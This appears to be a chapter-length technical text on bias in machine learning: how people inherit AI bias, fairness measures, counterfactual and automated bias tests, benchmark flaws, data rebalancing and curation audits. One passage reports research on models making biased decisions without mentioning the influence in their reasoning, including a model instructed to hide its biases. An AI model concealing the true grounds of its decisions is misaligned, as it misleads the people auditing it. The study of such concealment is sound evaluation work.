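In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on synthetic text can transmit prejudice against a social group even when the text never refers to that group. Developers therefore can't show that synthetic text is safe to train on just by reading or filtering it. They also need to know which model wrote it.

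### People who learn from a biased system

The limit on the feedback loop holds only if people keep judging as they did before using the model. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether they do. Participants decided whether pictured samples of dark and light cells had a fictitious disease, according to which colour was more common. Some also saw recommendations from a supposed AI system, which were correct for 50 of the 60 samples and wrong for the other ten, in which the colours were split 40/60.

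In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those with the AI misclassified 2.2 of these ten samples on average, compared with 0.7 for those without it. The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, also tested participants after the AI was switched off. While it was on, its users misclassified 35% of the 40/60 samples, compared with 6% for people working alone. After it was switched off, the figures were 18% and 5%. When given new samples with a 50/50 split, the AI's former users also classified them in the direction of its bias more often than the others (2.9 times out of five, compared with 2.2).

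A third experiment, with 197 people, varied whether they started with or without the AI. Those who used the AI first misclassified 37% of the 40/60 samples with it and 33% without it, a drop that could be due to chance. Those who started without it misclassified 7%, then 37% once they had the AI. Practising first without the AI didn't protect people, and neither did noticing that it made mistakes, which 81% of participants did.

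The second phase began immediately after the AI was switched off, so these experiments can't show how long the bias lasts. The participants also weren't doctors, but *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* mentions a case study in which clinicians' decisions changed unintentionally after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. It also found that warnings reduced the bias people acquired.

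Glickman and Sharot traced a bias from people to a network and back to people. The 50 people who labeled the training data called 53% of the sets of faces sad, and the network trained on their labels classified 65% as sad. New participants then judged 300 sets and could change each answer after seeing the network's. Before they saw any of the network's answers, they had called 49.9% of the sets sad. Once they started seeing them, their first answers were "sad" for an average of 56.3% of the sets, and for 61.4% in the last block, although they gave each first answer before seeing the network's answer for that set.

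When people took the network's place in the chain, the bias did not grow, partly because people passed on a smaller skew than the network did (55% instead of 65%). The network also influenced participants less when they thought its answers came from a person. The whole project had 1,401 participants, and in some of its experiments an accurate AI improved their judgement.

### Recruiters who follow biased recommendations

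Many employers rely on human reviewers to catch an AI system's mistakes. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this safeguard with 528 online participants, who acted as recruiters in 1,526 scenarios. Each scenario had five male candidates. Two White candidates and two Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Participants had four minutes to choose three, so anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate had to choose both candidates from one pair and only one from the other.

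The table shows how often the AI and the participants favoured the White candidates. The moderate levels of bias come from tests of real language models.

| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
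| Moderately favour the others | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Always favour White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Always favour the others | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Participants matched the AI's bias almost exactly when it was moderate and resisted it only slightly when it was extreme. They followed the AI's recommendations whether or not these matched common stereotypes. The recommendations influenced even participants who rated them as poor. For high-status jobs, an AI that always favoured non-White candidates made participants about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates.

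The experiment probably overstates how readily people would follow the AI in many real decisions. The candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following its recommendation, and those with no other reason to choose could sensibly use it to break the tie. The experiment doesn't show that recruiters would pass over a much stronger candidate. But close calls are common in hiring, and if a system sways most of them in the same direction, the total effect can be large.

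Taking an implicit association test before choosing candidates seemed to shift selections by about 13% towards people who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. None of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant, so further research is needed to test whether the effect is real.

If an employer later trains a new screening model on such choices, its records will list them as human decisions. In Taori and Hashimoto's formula, they would count towards $m$, the human examples that are supposed to limit how much the feedback loop amplifies bias, even though much of their skew came from the previous model.

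## How bias is detected

An employer can't show that its next model is fair using only records that mix people's judgements with an earlier model's outputs. It has to test the new model, and the tests it can run depend on what the employer already knows.

### Comparing known groups

If testers know which groups matter and who belongs to each, they can compare error rates group by group. The main difficulty is sample size. If a model is right on a fraction $p$ of $n$ test cases, the 95% interval for its true accuracy is approximately

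$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 25 cases and 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way. Narrowing it to 5 points takes about 250 cases. Measuring the difference in accuracy between two groups to within 5 points takes about 490 cases from each group.

When testers check many small groups, some groups can score low by chance. Suppose a model is 80% accurate for each of 20 groups, and the testers have 25 cases from each. The lowest score among the groups will be about 64% on average. Testers who find a low-scoring group this way should test it again on new cases.

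### Why fairness measures conflict

Even with large samples, evaluators must choose what to compare across groups. Common standards include equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration. For a yes-or-no decision, calibration requires each answer, "yes" or "no", to be right equally often in every group.

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 50 would repay a loan, and in group B, 20 would. The lender's model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't, whatever their group.

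| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved, would default | 10 | 16 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% |
| Approved applicants who repay | 80% | 50% |

The error rates are equal, but the selection rates are not, and approved applicants in group B are less likely to repay than those in group A. The lender could raise the repayment rate in group B to 80% by approving only 4 of the people who would default instead of 16. It would then approve 5% of the defaulters in group B and 20% of those in group A, so the error rates would differ. To equalize the selection rates, it would have to approve 50 people from group B, and at least 30 of them would default.

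The conflict doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If $b$ is the share of a group that would repay, $t$ the share of those people the model approves, and $f$ the share of the others it approves, then among approved applicants

$$\frac{\text{repay}}{\text{default}} = \frac{t}{f} \times \frac{b}{1-b}$$

When $t$ and $f$ are the same for both groups but $b$ differs, the left side must also differ, unless the model approves no defaulters. Even then, the selection rates would be unequal.

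This conflict was central to a dispute over COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as White defendants. The developer replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. Both statements can be true because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups.

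Error rates matter most to people whom a model wrongly turns down, while calibration matters to anyone who has to act on a score. Both measures require correct labels. The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, for example, was calibrated for cost but not for illness. Labels can also be missing, since a lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

### Counterfactual pairs

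If testers suspect that an attribute affects decisions, they can make counterfactual pairs, which differ only in that attribute. To test for gender bias in hiring, they might take a real CV, change the first name and pronouns, and leave the qualifications unchanged. They also have to look for less obvious clues to gender, such as membership of a women's chess club.

Suppose a model judges 1,000 such pairs and treats both versions alike in 940 of them. In 45 pairs it invites only the woman to an interview, and in 15 only the man. The effect is $(45 - 15)/1{,}000$, or 3 percentage points in favour of women. McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the decision changed:

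$$\chi^2 = \frac{(45-15)^2}{45+15} = 15$$

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The margin of error on the effect is about 1.5 percentage points. If the testers had compared 1,000 men with 1,000 different women, and about half of them got interviews, the margin would have been 4.4 points and the testers could have missed the bias.

Some decisions will change by chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Chance changes should favour each version about equally often, so only the imbalance is evidence of bias. But biases can cancel out and leave an overall effect of zero, for example if a model favours women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs.

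The measured effect is also narrower than the full effect of being a woman. If a model penalizes career breaks, and more women than men take them, pairs of otherwise identical CVs won't reveal the disadvantage.

Names are convenient for these tests but carry other information. Changing Emily to Lakisha may change the model's estimate of an applicant's family income as well as her race, and changing Dorothy to Madison probably makes her seem decades younger. Testers can reduce this problem by using many names for each group and matching them for typical age and social background. Stating the attribute outright avoids the problem but makes the prompt look more like a bias test. Matched-guise tests, which compare dialects, have a similar problem because a dialect can also suggest class or region.

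### Finding weak groups nobody listed

Testers who don't know which bias to look for can start from the model's mistakes. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Nimit Sohoni and colleagues (2020) clustered examples that had similar embeddings in a trained network. Testers can then compare error rates between clusters. With the collapsed-lung detector, such a method might separate patients with chest drains from those without, even if nobody had recorded who had one.

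Someone still has to work out what the examples in a cluster have in common, because the method only numbers the clusters. *UNMASK* mentions later work that turns systematic errors into written descriptions. A cluster's high error rate may also come from blurry photos rather than a shortcut.

### Proposing shortcuts and testing them

*UNMASK*, an automated method from August 2026, produces descriptions that a computer can check. It works in four steps:

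1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns that might be shortcuts. It writes each one as a line of code that returns "true" or "false" for any example.
2. After removing duplicates and repairing faulty code, the program keeps patterns that go with a label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. It checks whether the classifier chooses that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
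4. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. If the probability of the associated label falls significantly, the program counts the pattern as a shortcut that the classifier uses.

Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on MultiNLI, the sentence-pair data set. The language model suggested 625 patterns, and ten remained after the statistical checks. Tests on two older language models confirmed nine of the ten for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows five of the ten patterns. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

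| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Drop after editing | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 15.0 points | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.3 | 11.1 points | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.4 | 6.8 points | BERT |
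| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 points | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last row that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. This is generally true, but the row is weak evidence for it. The average drop was nearly as large as for negation, and the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to confirm the drop.

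Film reviews provide a better check. Words such as "stupid" and "superb" correlate strongly with a reviewer's opinion because they express it, so they aren't shortcuts. Editing out such words while keeping the opinion barely changed BERT's predictions, and none of the 13 patterns with enough examples counted as a shortcut.

In a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, the method found patterns covering six of eight identity groups without any information about which comments mentioned them. A list of the ten words most associated with toxicity contained only insults. Removing terms for sexual orientation lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 49 percentage points.

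The largest drop, 67 points, came from removing words such as "idiot". This drop is harder to interpret because an insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic, and removing it can easily make the comment less toxic. The edits also removed several patterns at once when they occurred together, so each figure is an upper limit on what one pattern contributes. In an audit of 100 edited examples, 94 kept the correct label. The method can't find shortcuts based on tone or topic unless a line of code can detect them.

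### Influences missing from the written reasoning

Checking the reasoning a model writes before it answers for openly biased statements can miss bias in the answer. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) classified 27,308 pieces of reasoning from five models and found that such statements were only one of several behaviours associated with biased answers about gender. Some biased answers followed logically correct reasoning.

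In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for influences that models don't mention. They gave a language model 30 sample inputs, such as loan applications, and had it suggest attributes that might affect the decision. For many inputs, it then wrote one version with the attribute and one without, and the model under test decided on both.

The researchers reported an attribute if the changed decisions leaned significantly in one direction and the model cited the attribute as a reason in no more than 30% of those decisions. Because testing many attributes produces false alarms, they divided the 5% significance level by the number of attributes. With 50 attributes, each would need a $p$-value below 0.001.

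One study tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, and found effects of 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Adding a sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other, without mentioning religion in either.

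Testers might not have thought of some of the attributes. Two Gemma models approved more loans when the application was written in a formal tone, and QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages.

Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the tests measured the same bias in the same model with slightly different wording, and the 95% intervals for about a third of the reported effects included zero. All the hiring decisions were for software engineering, so we can't tell from them whether the models would favour women for jobs such as nursing.

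Automatically generated pairs can also contain mistakes. For example, one applicant with a Hispanic name was given a Hindu affiliation. A quality check removed 42% of the suggested attributes, often because the two versions differed in more than the attribute.

Arcuschin and colleagues measured how much the search misses by instructing a model to apply particular biases. The search found 34 of the 40 biases the model was told to hide, and correctly set aside all 40 it was told to state openly. A model with few unmentioned biases may still be unfair. Grok 4.1 Fast had few partly because it discussed applicants' demographics so often, including in decisions that those details influenced.

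### Tracing bias to training examples

With access to the training data, researchers can estimate which examples pushed a network towards a biased output. A training step on example $i$ changes the weights by $-\eta \nabla L_i$, where $L_i$ is the loss on that example. If $L_b$ is the loss for producing the biased output, the step lowers it by about

$$\eta \, \nabla L_b \cdot \nabla L_i$$

In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima Pruthi and colleagues (2020) add up this quantity over training. A high total means the example made the biased output more likely.

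Lists of the most influential training examples can expose a mislabelled photo or an unusual document, but they are less useful for finding a shortcut that thousands of examples support. In the data for Jigsaw's toxicity model, roughly 370 toxic comments contained the word "gay". Each may have had little influence on its own, so adding up the influence of all the comments with the word would be more informative. The total is still only an estimate. The direct check is to remove those comments and retrain the network, which takes a lot of computation for a large model.

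### Reading and switching off internal features

Testers with access to the network can also look for features that represent an attribute such as gender. Yang and colleagues trained classifiers that showed how strongly X-ray models encoded such attributes, but not whether the models used them. To find out, testers have to change or switch off the feature and see whether the model's decisions change.

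Karvonen and Marks (2025), cited by Arcuschin and colleagues, found that models' internal representations of demographics drive biases in hiring decisions. But locating the parts of a model responsible for bias can be difficult. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) tested attention heads, the parts of a language model that control how much each word draws on the others. Intervening on the heads that a standard method identified as biased had no significant effect on results for any of three sets of questions.

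The sets contained only 36, 80 and 100 questions, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. On the smallest set, the apparent change of 8 points came from three answers. Still, a score that links a head to bias is not enough evidence that switching off that head will help.

### Flaws in stereotype benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions that lets researchers compare models, but it can be faulty. Many stereotype benchmarks compare the probabilities a model gives to similar sentences. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) describes one that contrasts "People who live in trailer parks are alcoholics" with the same sentence about mansions.

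In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined four benchmarks built from pairs of contrasting sentences. Many pairs contained no clear stereotype, or one with no obvious connection to harm, and others differed in more than the group they mentioned. If one sentence calls a poor man lazy and the other calls a rich man generous, a model may choose one over the other for reasons unrelated to wealth.

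The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, or BBQ, uses questions with three possible answers. A hypothetical example in its style describes an older man and a younger man trying to book a taxi by phone, then asks who struggled with the app. The right answer is "unknown" until another sentence reveals who it was. If $r$ is the share of stereotypical choices among the answers other than "unknown", *MASCRDM* (2026) gives the bias score for questions without enough information as

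$$100 \times (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times (2r - 1)$$

A model that is right 90% of the time and chooses the stereotype in 80% of its mistakes scores 6. At 98% accuracy, the score can't exceed 2 even if every mistake is stereotypical. The benchmark is therefore of little use for detecting bias in models that have learned to answer "unknown".

Recent models are close to that point, and GPT-4 was already close in the tests by Bai and colleagues. OpenAI reported that o1-preview correctly answered 94% of the BBQ questions that have a clear answer, up from 72% for GPT-4o. Even the small GPT-5-nano scored 90.4% on the benchmark, according to an entry in the AI vulnerability database AVID (2026). Anthropic still included BBQ in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. For GPT-5.6, the only bias evaluation OpenAI lists is "first-person fairness", which tests whether answers change with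 the user's name.

The wording of the prompt also affects the scores. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran BBQ on 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They presented the answer options in 11 formats, such as letters, numbers or bullets, and asked for the answer either before or after the reasons. For a typical model and category of bias, these choices accounted for 55% of the variation in scores on questions with a clear answer and 61% on questions without one. The models' rankings changed greatly from one format to another.

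Those percentages compare the effect of format with random variation between repeated runs of the same model. They don't mean that format matters more than the choice of model, although the changes in ranking show that it can matter as much. Some of the reversals are also smaller than they sound. For one model, the score on sexual orientation went from −0.145 to +0.005 on a scale from −1 to 1, a change from a modest bias to almost none.

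### Do benchmark scores predict behaviour in use?

Lum and colleagues used the same three measures of bias to compare three artificial tests of gender and occupation with three more realistic writing tasks: bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the 13-billion-parameter model was the least biased on all the artificial tests. On the writing tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the average of three expected from choosing a model at random.

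The models are old, and seven models from two families are too few to rule out a weak relationship. But results from the different writing tasks didn't agree with one another either. A developer who tests a model's bedtime stories for bias therefore learns little about bias in the language exercises it writes, even though both tasks are realistic.

Tang and colleagues looked for more consistent behaviour by having two copies of a model discuss benchmark questions. They gave one copy an identity, such as "a Black physician", and counted how often each copy adopted the other's answer after a disagreement. In six combinations of model and identity, copies described as Black, older or female changed their answers less often than those described as White, young or male, and the difference was significant on all three benchmarks. Most other combinations showed no such consistency. A debate between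 two copies of a model also differs greatly from how most people use one.

To reflect real use more closely, *HALF* (2025) combines 12 data sets based on realistic tasks and gives more weight to those where bias would do more harm. The most serious uses count three times as much as news summaries and general chatbots. These weights are a judgement about harm. A good total can hide a bad result on one task, so someone choosing a model for a single task would still need its score for that task.

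## Correcting the data

If a test shows that a model relies on a spurious feature, its developers can change the training data so that the feature no longer predicts the label. They can give some examples more weight than others, remove examples or add new ones.

### Balancing the bird photos

Ordinary training on the 1,000 bird photos selects the background rule because 950 of the photos have a matching background. Reweighting makes all four groups count equally, however many photos each contains. The training program then minimizes the average of the groups' losses,

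$$E_{\text{balanced}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_g E_g$$

so a photo from a group of 25 counts 19 times as much as one from a group of 475. Waterbirds on land now count as much as waterbirds on water, and the same goes for landbirds, which makes the background useless as a clue. The background rule's error rises from 0.05 to 0.50, while the shape rule's stays at 0.10. Training therefore selects the shape rule. Worst-group accuracy rises from 0% to 90%, but average accuracy in the original context falls from 95% to 90%. Someone who is sure that 95% of backgrounds will always match has no reason to accept that loss.

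Subsampling achieves the same balance by keeping only 25 photos from each group. A developer could also collect 450 more photos for each of the two rare groups.

| Method | Photos used | Photos with mismatched backgrounds | Equivalent number of equally weighted photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 1,000 | 50 | 190 |
| Subsampling | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Collecting more | 1,900 | 950 | 1,900 |

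The last column is $(\sum k_i)^2 / \sum k_i^2$, where $k_i$ is the weight of photo $i$. An average over the reweighted photos is about as precise as an average over 190 equally weighted photos.

Reweighting does better than subsampling by this measure because it uses every photo. But both methods depend on the same 50 mismatched photos. If most of the 25 waterbirds on land are herons, counting each one 19 times won't teach the network much about ducks on grass. New photos of ducks on grass could, but rare cases are often hard to find.

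### When weights stop working

In a network trained with cross-entropy, an example that counts $k$ times influences each training step in proportion to

$$\frac{k}{1+e^{m}} \approx e^{-(m-\ln k)}$$

where $m$ measures the network's confidence in the right answer. The approximation holds once $m$ is fairly large. Counting a photo 19 times then has about the same effect as lowering its $m$ by $\ln 19 = 2.94$.

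This matters a lot while $m$ is around 3. But a large network can fit every training photo, memorizing the rare ones if necessary, and keep raising $m$ to 20 or more. By then every photo's influence is close to zero, and a difference of 2.94 hardly matters.

Byrd and Lipton observed this in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019). Importance weights affected their networks early in training, but the effect faded as training continued. Penalizing large connection weights restored some of it. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that subsampling worked better than reweighting for very large networks. With reweighting, a network can still use the background for the 950 matching photos and memorize the other 50. If it relied on the background after subsampling to 25 photos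 in each group, it would have to memorize half of the data.

### Counterfactual augmentation

Developers can also create missing examples by editing existing ones. Counterfactual augmentation adds the other half of each counterfactual pair to the training set. If a program pastes every bird onto the opposite kind of background and keeps the originals, the 1,000 photos become 2,000, with 500 in each group.

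In text, an editor can instead change the core feature and leave the rest unchanged. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had crowd workers reverse the opinion in film reviews with as few changes as possible. A network trained on the original reviews correctly classified 79.3% of new original reviews but only 55.7% of edited ones. Training on both raised these figures to 81.7% and 92.0%.

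The large gain is on reviews edited in the same way as the training data, so the network may have partly learned the editors' habits. When Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested sentence-pair models on data from other sources, they found that *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. Joshi and He suggest in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) that editors change only some of the core features, so a model may fail to learn the others. For example, if every editor swaps "great" for "terrible", the model may not learn to recognize sarcasm.

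Automatic edits can also produce unnatural text. A program that swaps "she" and "he" will produce sentences about men giving birth. In Spanish, changing "el ingeniero" to "la ingeniera" also requires changing its adjectives. Ran Zmigrod and colleagues (2019) developed a method that makes such changes throughout the sentence, and it reduced gender stereotyping by an average factor of 2.5 across four languages.

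An unnatural edit can create a new shortcut. Suppose the pasted birds have a faint outline and the original photos don't. A network could then predict the bird that usually appears on that background when there is no outline, and the other bird when there is one. It would classify 1,900 of the 2,000 photos correctly but misclassify an unedited photo of a duck on grass. One precaution is to paste each bird onto both a new matching background and a mismatched one, so that every photo is edited in the same way.

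Rearranging examples carries a similar risk. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes VQA-CP, a set of questions about images that researchers redistributed between training and testing to expose shortcuts. Other researchers found that randomly generated answers could "solve" it.

### Why balanced labels are not enough

The labels of the 1,000 bird photos are already balanced, with 500 waterbirds and 500 landbirds, but a network trained on them in the ordinary way still learns to classify birds by background. Balancing the backgrounds within each label removes that shortcut but not any others.

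Suppose each photo also contains an object, such as a boat or a tractor, that matches the bird 95% of the time, and that the background, object and shape cues are wrong independently of one another. The table shows the accuracy of the best classifier for each version of the training data.

| Misleading clues in the photo | Original data | Backgrounds balanced | Backgrounds and objects balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
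| None | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Background only | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Object only | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 90% |

In the original data, a misleading object and a correct background cancel out, so the classifier decides by shape. Once the background is uninformative, the object outweighs the shape, and the classifier always predicts the class associated with the object. Correcting the background bias has made the object bias much worse. Zhiheng Li and colleagues (2023) called this *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*.

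Balancing both features would solve the problem in this example, but only one or two photos in 500 would have both a misleading background and a misleading object. Each additional feature doubles the number of groups.

Developers can balance a data set only for features that someone has labelled. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2019), Tianlu Wang and colleagues balanced photo collections so that each label appeared equally often with men and women. Their models still amplified the associations between labels and gender. Clothing or other objects in the photos could still link the labels to gender.

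### Choosing which examples to keep

To save computing power, developers often train on a coreset, a small selected part of a data set. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how such selection affects shortcuts in ten data sets. They first compared random subsets containing 40% of the data with subsets of the same size, balanced across groups as far as the data allowed. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy on seven data sets, including Waterbirds (from 58.2% to 83.3%), and lowered it on the other three, including a collection of online comments (from 77.4% to 72.0%).

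The researchers also tested methods that don't need group labels. A common one trains a network on all the data, then scores each example by the distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the right answer. Because networks tend to learn shortcuts, the examples with large errors are often the exceptions to them. To measure the bias in a subset, Dharmasiri and colleagues took the highest value of

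$$\frac{P(\text{feature} \mid \text{label})}{P(\text{feature})}$$

which is 1 if there is no association and 1.9 for the 1,000 bird photos. In one version of UrbanCars, a set of artificial images of cars, a random tenth of the data scored 1.92 and the most difficult tenth scored 1.54.

A less biased subset didn't always produce a better model. Dharmasiri and colleagues took the same number of photos from each group in Waterbirds and UrbanCars, choosing either the most difficult ones or random ones. Training on the difficult photos gave similar or lower accuracy on the worst-performing group. Mislabelled examples get high difficulty scores, so selecting for difficulty can fill a small subset with errors. They suggest choosing difficult examples only if the subset is large enough for a model trained on it to match the average accuracy of one trained on a random subset.

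*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* tries to separate photos with unusual backgrounds from photos of birds that are hard to recognize. It trains two networks. The first gives extra weight to the examples it already gets right, which strengthens its reliance on the background as a shortcut. The second trains with the first network's log-probabilities added to its own output. If the first gives "waterbird" a probability of 95% because of the water, the second needs enough evidence from the bird itself to outweigh that prediction.

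Each photo has a background score and a bird score, which are its average losses in the two networks. The method keeps photos with difficult backgrounds, then uses the bird score to fill the remaining places from the other photos. The table shows the worst-group accuracy of ordinary networks trained on different selections. MetaShift and this version of UrbanCars both have misleading backgrounds.

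| Training data | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, labels balanced | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| All, groups balanced | 90.0% | 81.5% | 75.7% | 74.5% |
| Random 10% | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| Random 10%, groups balanced | 92.7% | 71.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |
| 10% chosen by the method | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

The method matched or beat balancing by group without using group labels. On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%, a trade-off similar to the one in the bird example. Discarding data after balancing the groups helped on two data sets and hurt on the other two, so neither subsampling nor using all the data is always better.

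A ten percent subset also happens to suit Waterbirds, whose training set has 4,795 photos, 240 of them with mismatched backgrounds. A subset of about 480 can therefore be half exceptions. The method saves no computation the first time, because it has to train two networks on all the data before choosing the subset. It also assumes that networks learn the spurious feature first. If the core feature is easier to learn, the method could keep the wrong examples. Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in a method that infers contexts from a biased network.

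### An audit of 194 vision-language models

These experiments used small data sets with known groups. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) looked for similar effects in 194 public models that match images with text, as CLIP does. The models had 63 million to 3.6 billion weights, and their 24 training sets had 13 million to 12.8 billion examples.

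None of the models received further training. To classify an image, each chose the description whose embedding was closest to the image's. The researchers used three tests:

- ImageNet measures overall accuracy across 1,000 kinds of object.
- CelebA asks whether a celebrity's hair is blonde, with gender as the spurious feature.
- UrbanCars asks whether a car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup. Both the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can mislead the model.

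The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if two rankings of the models agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Each model divides an image into patches before processing it.

| Property of the model | ImageNet, overall accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

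Larger models were better at ImageNet but hardly any better on the worst group in UrbanCars. Model size had a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy on images where the background and object both fitted the car, but only 0.16 where neither did. Training-set size had correlations of 0.53 and 0.54 with accuracy on the same two groups.

Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of them, but on UrbanCars it did better in 12 and worse in 13, with an average loss of 4.2 points. The results were erratic. In one model family, worst-group accuracy fell from 82.4% to 34.4% with the first increase in size, then rose to 50.4% with the next. This is good evidence that larger models aren't reliably more robust, but weaker evidence that increasing size makes them less robust.

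The wording of the descriptions also affects the result. With a different set of prompts, the correlation of 0.05 rose to 0.19. That is still weak, but with 194 models it is statistically significant if one treats the models as independent. The correlation for training-set size rose from 0.41 to 0.49.

### What the audit can't prove about curation

The researchers attribute a 25-point gap on UrbanCars to curation alone. Models trained on the curated set DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% in the worst group. Models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which is similar in size and which the researchers class as unfiltered, averaged 54.1%. Other comparisons in the same audit are less clear.

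| Training set | Curated or filtered? | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFNDR-2B | Yes | 78.0% | 78.7% |
| DFN-2B | Yes | 73.3% | 62.8% |
| DataComp-1B | Yes | 81.1% | 62.0% |
| CommonPool-1B | No | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | No | 77.7% | 54.1% |
| MetaCLIP2-2.5B | Yes | 84.2% | 49.7% |

Filtered DataComp-1B and unfiltered CommonPool-1B had the same average on UrbanCars, but DataComp-1B did much better on CelebA. MetaCLIP2-2.5B did worse on UrbanCars than the unfiltered set of the same size, but the 25-point gap almost disappeared on CelebA.

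These averages cover different kinds of model. DFNDR-2B comes from the same 2025 paper as MobileCLIP2, a family of models that averaged 80.1% on UrbanCars, so the models' design may account for some of the gap. DFNDR-2B was also produced with a technique called dataset reinforcement, in addition to filtering. In seven sets of models that differed only in their training data, larger and curated data sets tended to do better, which supports the general conclusion but not the 25-point figure.

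Enlarging a data set also helps only up to a point. In the unfiltered CommonPool sets, average worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 21.2% with 13 million examples to 62.0% with a billion, but was 60.8% with 12.8 billion. CLIP filtering can exclude some groups of people, which a test about cars can't detect.

### Documenting a data set

Documentation can help people notice correlations in a data set, though it doesn't change them. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first released in 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every data set come with written answers to standard questions about why and how people made it, what it contains, how they cleaned and labelled it, what uses it suits, and who maintains it. A datasheet listing each hospital's pneumonia rate for the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues used could have alerted developers to the shortcut before they trained a model.

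Paullada and colleagues describe an attempt to rebuild ImageNet by following its documented procedure. The new collection had different statistical properties. The researchers who built it traced the difference mostly to how many annotators had to agree on a label, so a datasheet should record such thresholds.

Documentation also can't remove a faulty data set from use. Paullada and colleagues cite a finding that hundreds of researchers kept using or citing copies of problematic face data sets months after their creators had withdrawn them.

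### The EU's duty to examine data for bias

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will soon require providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to look for bias in their data. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 10*, they must examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases.

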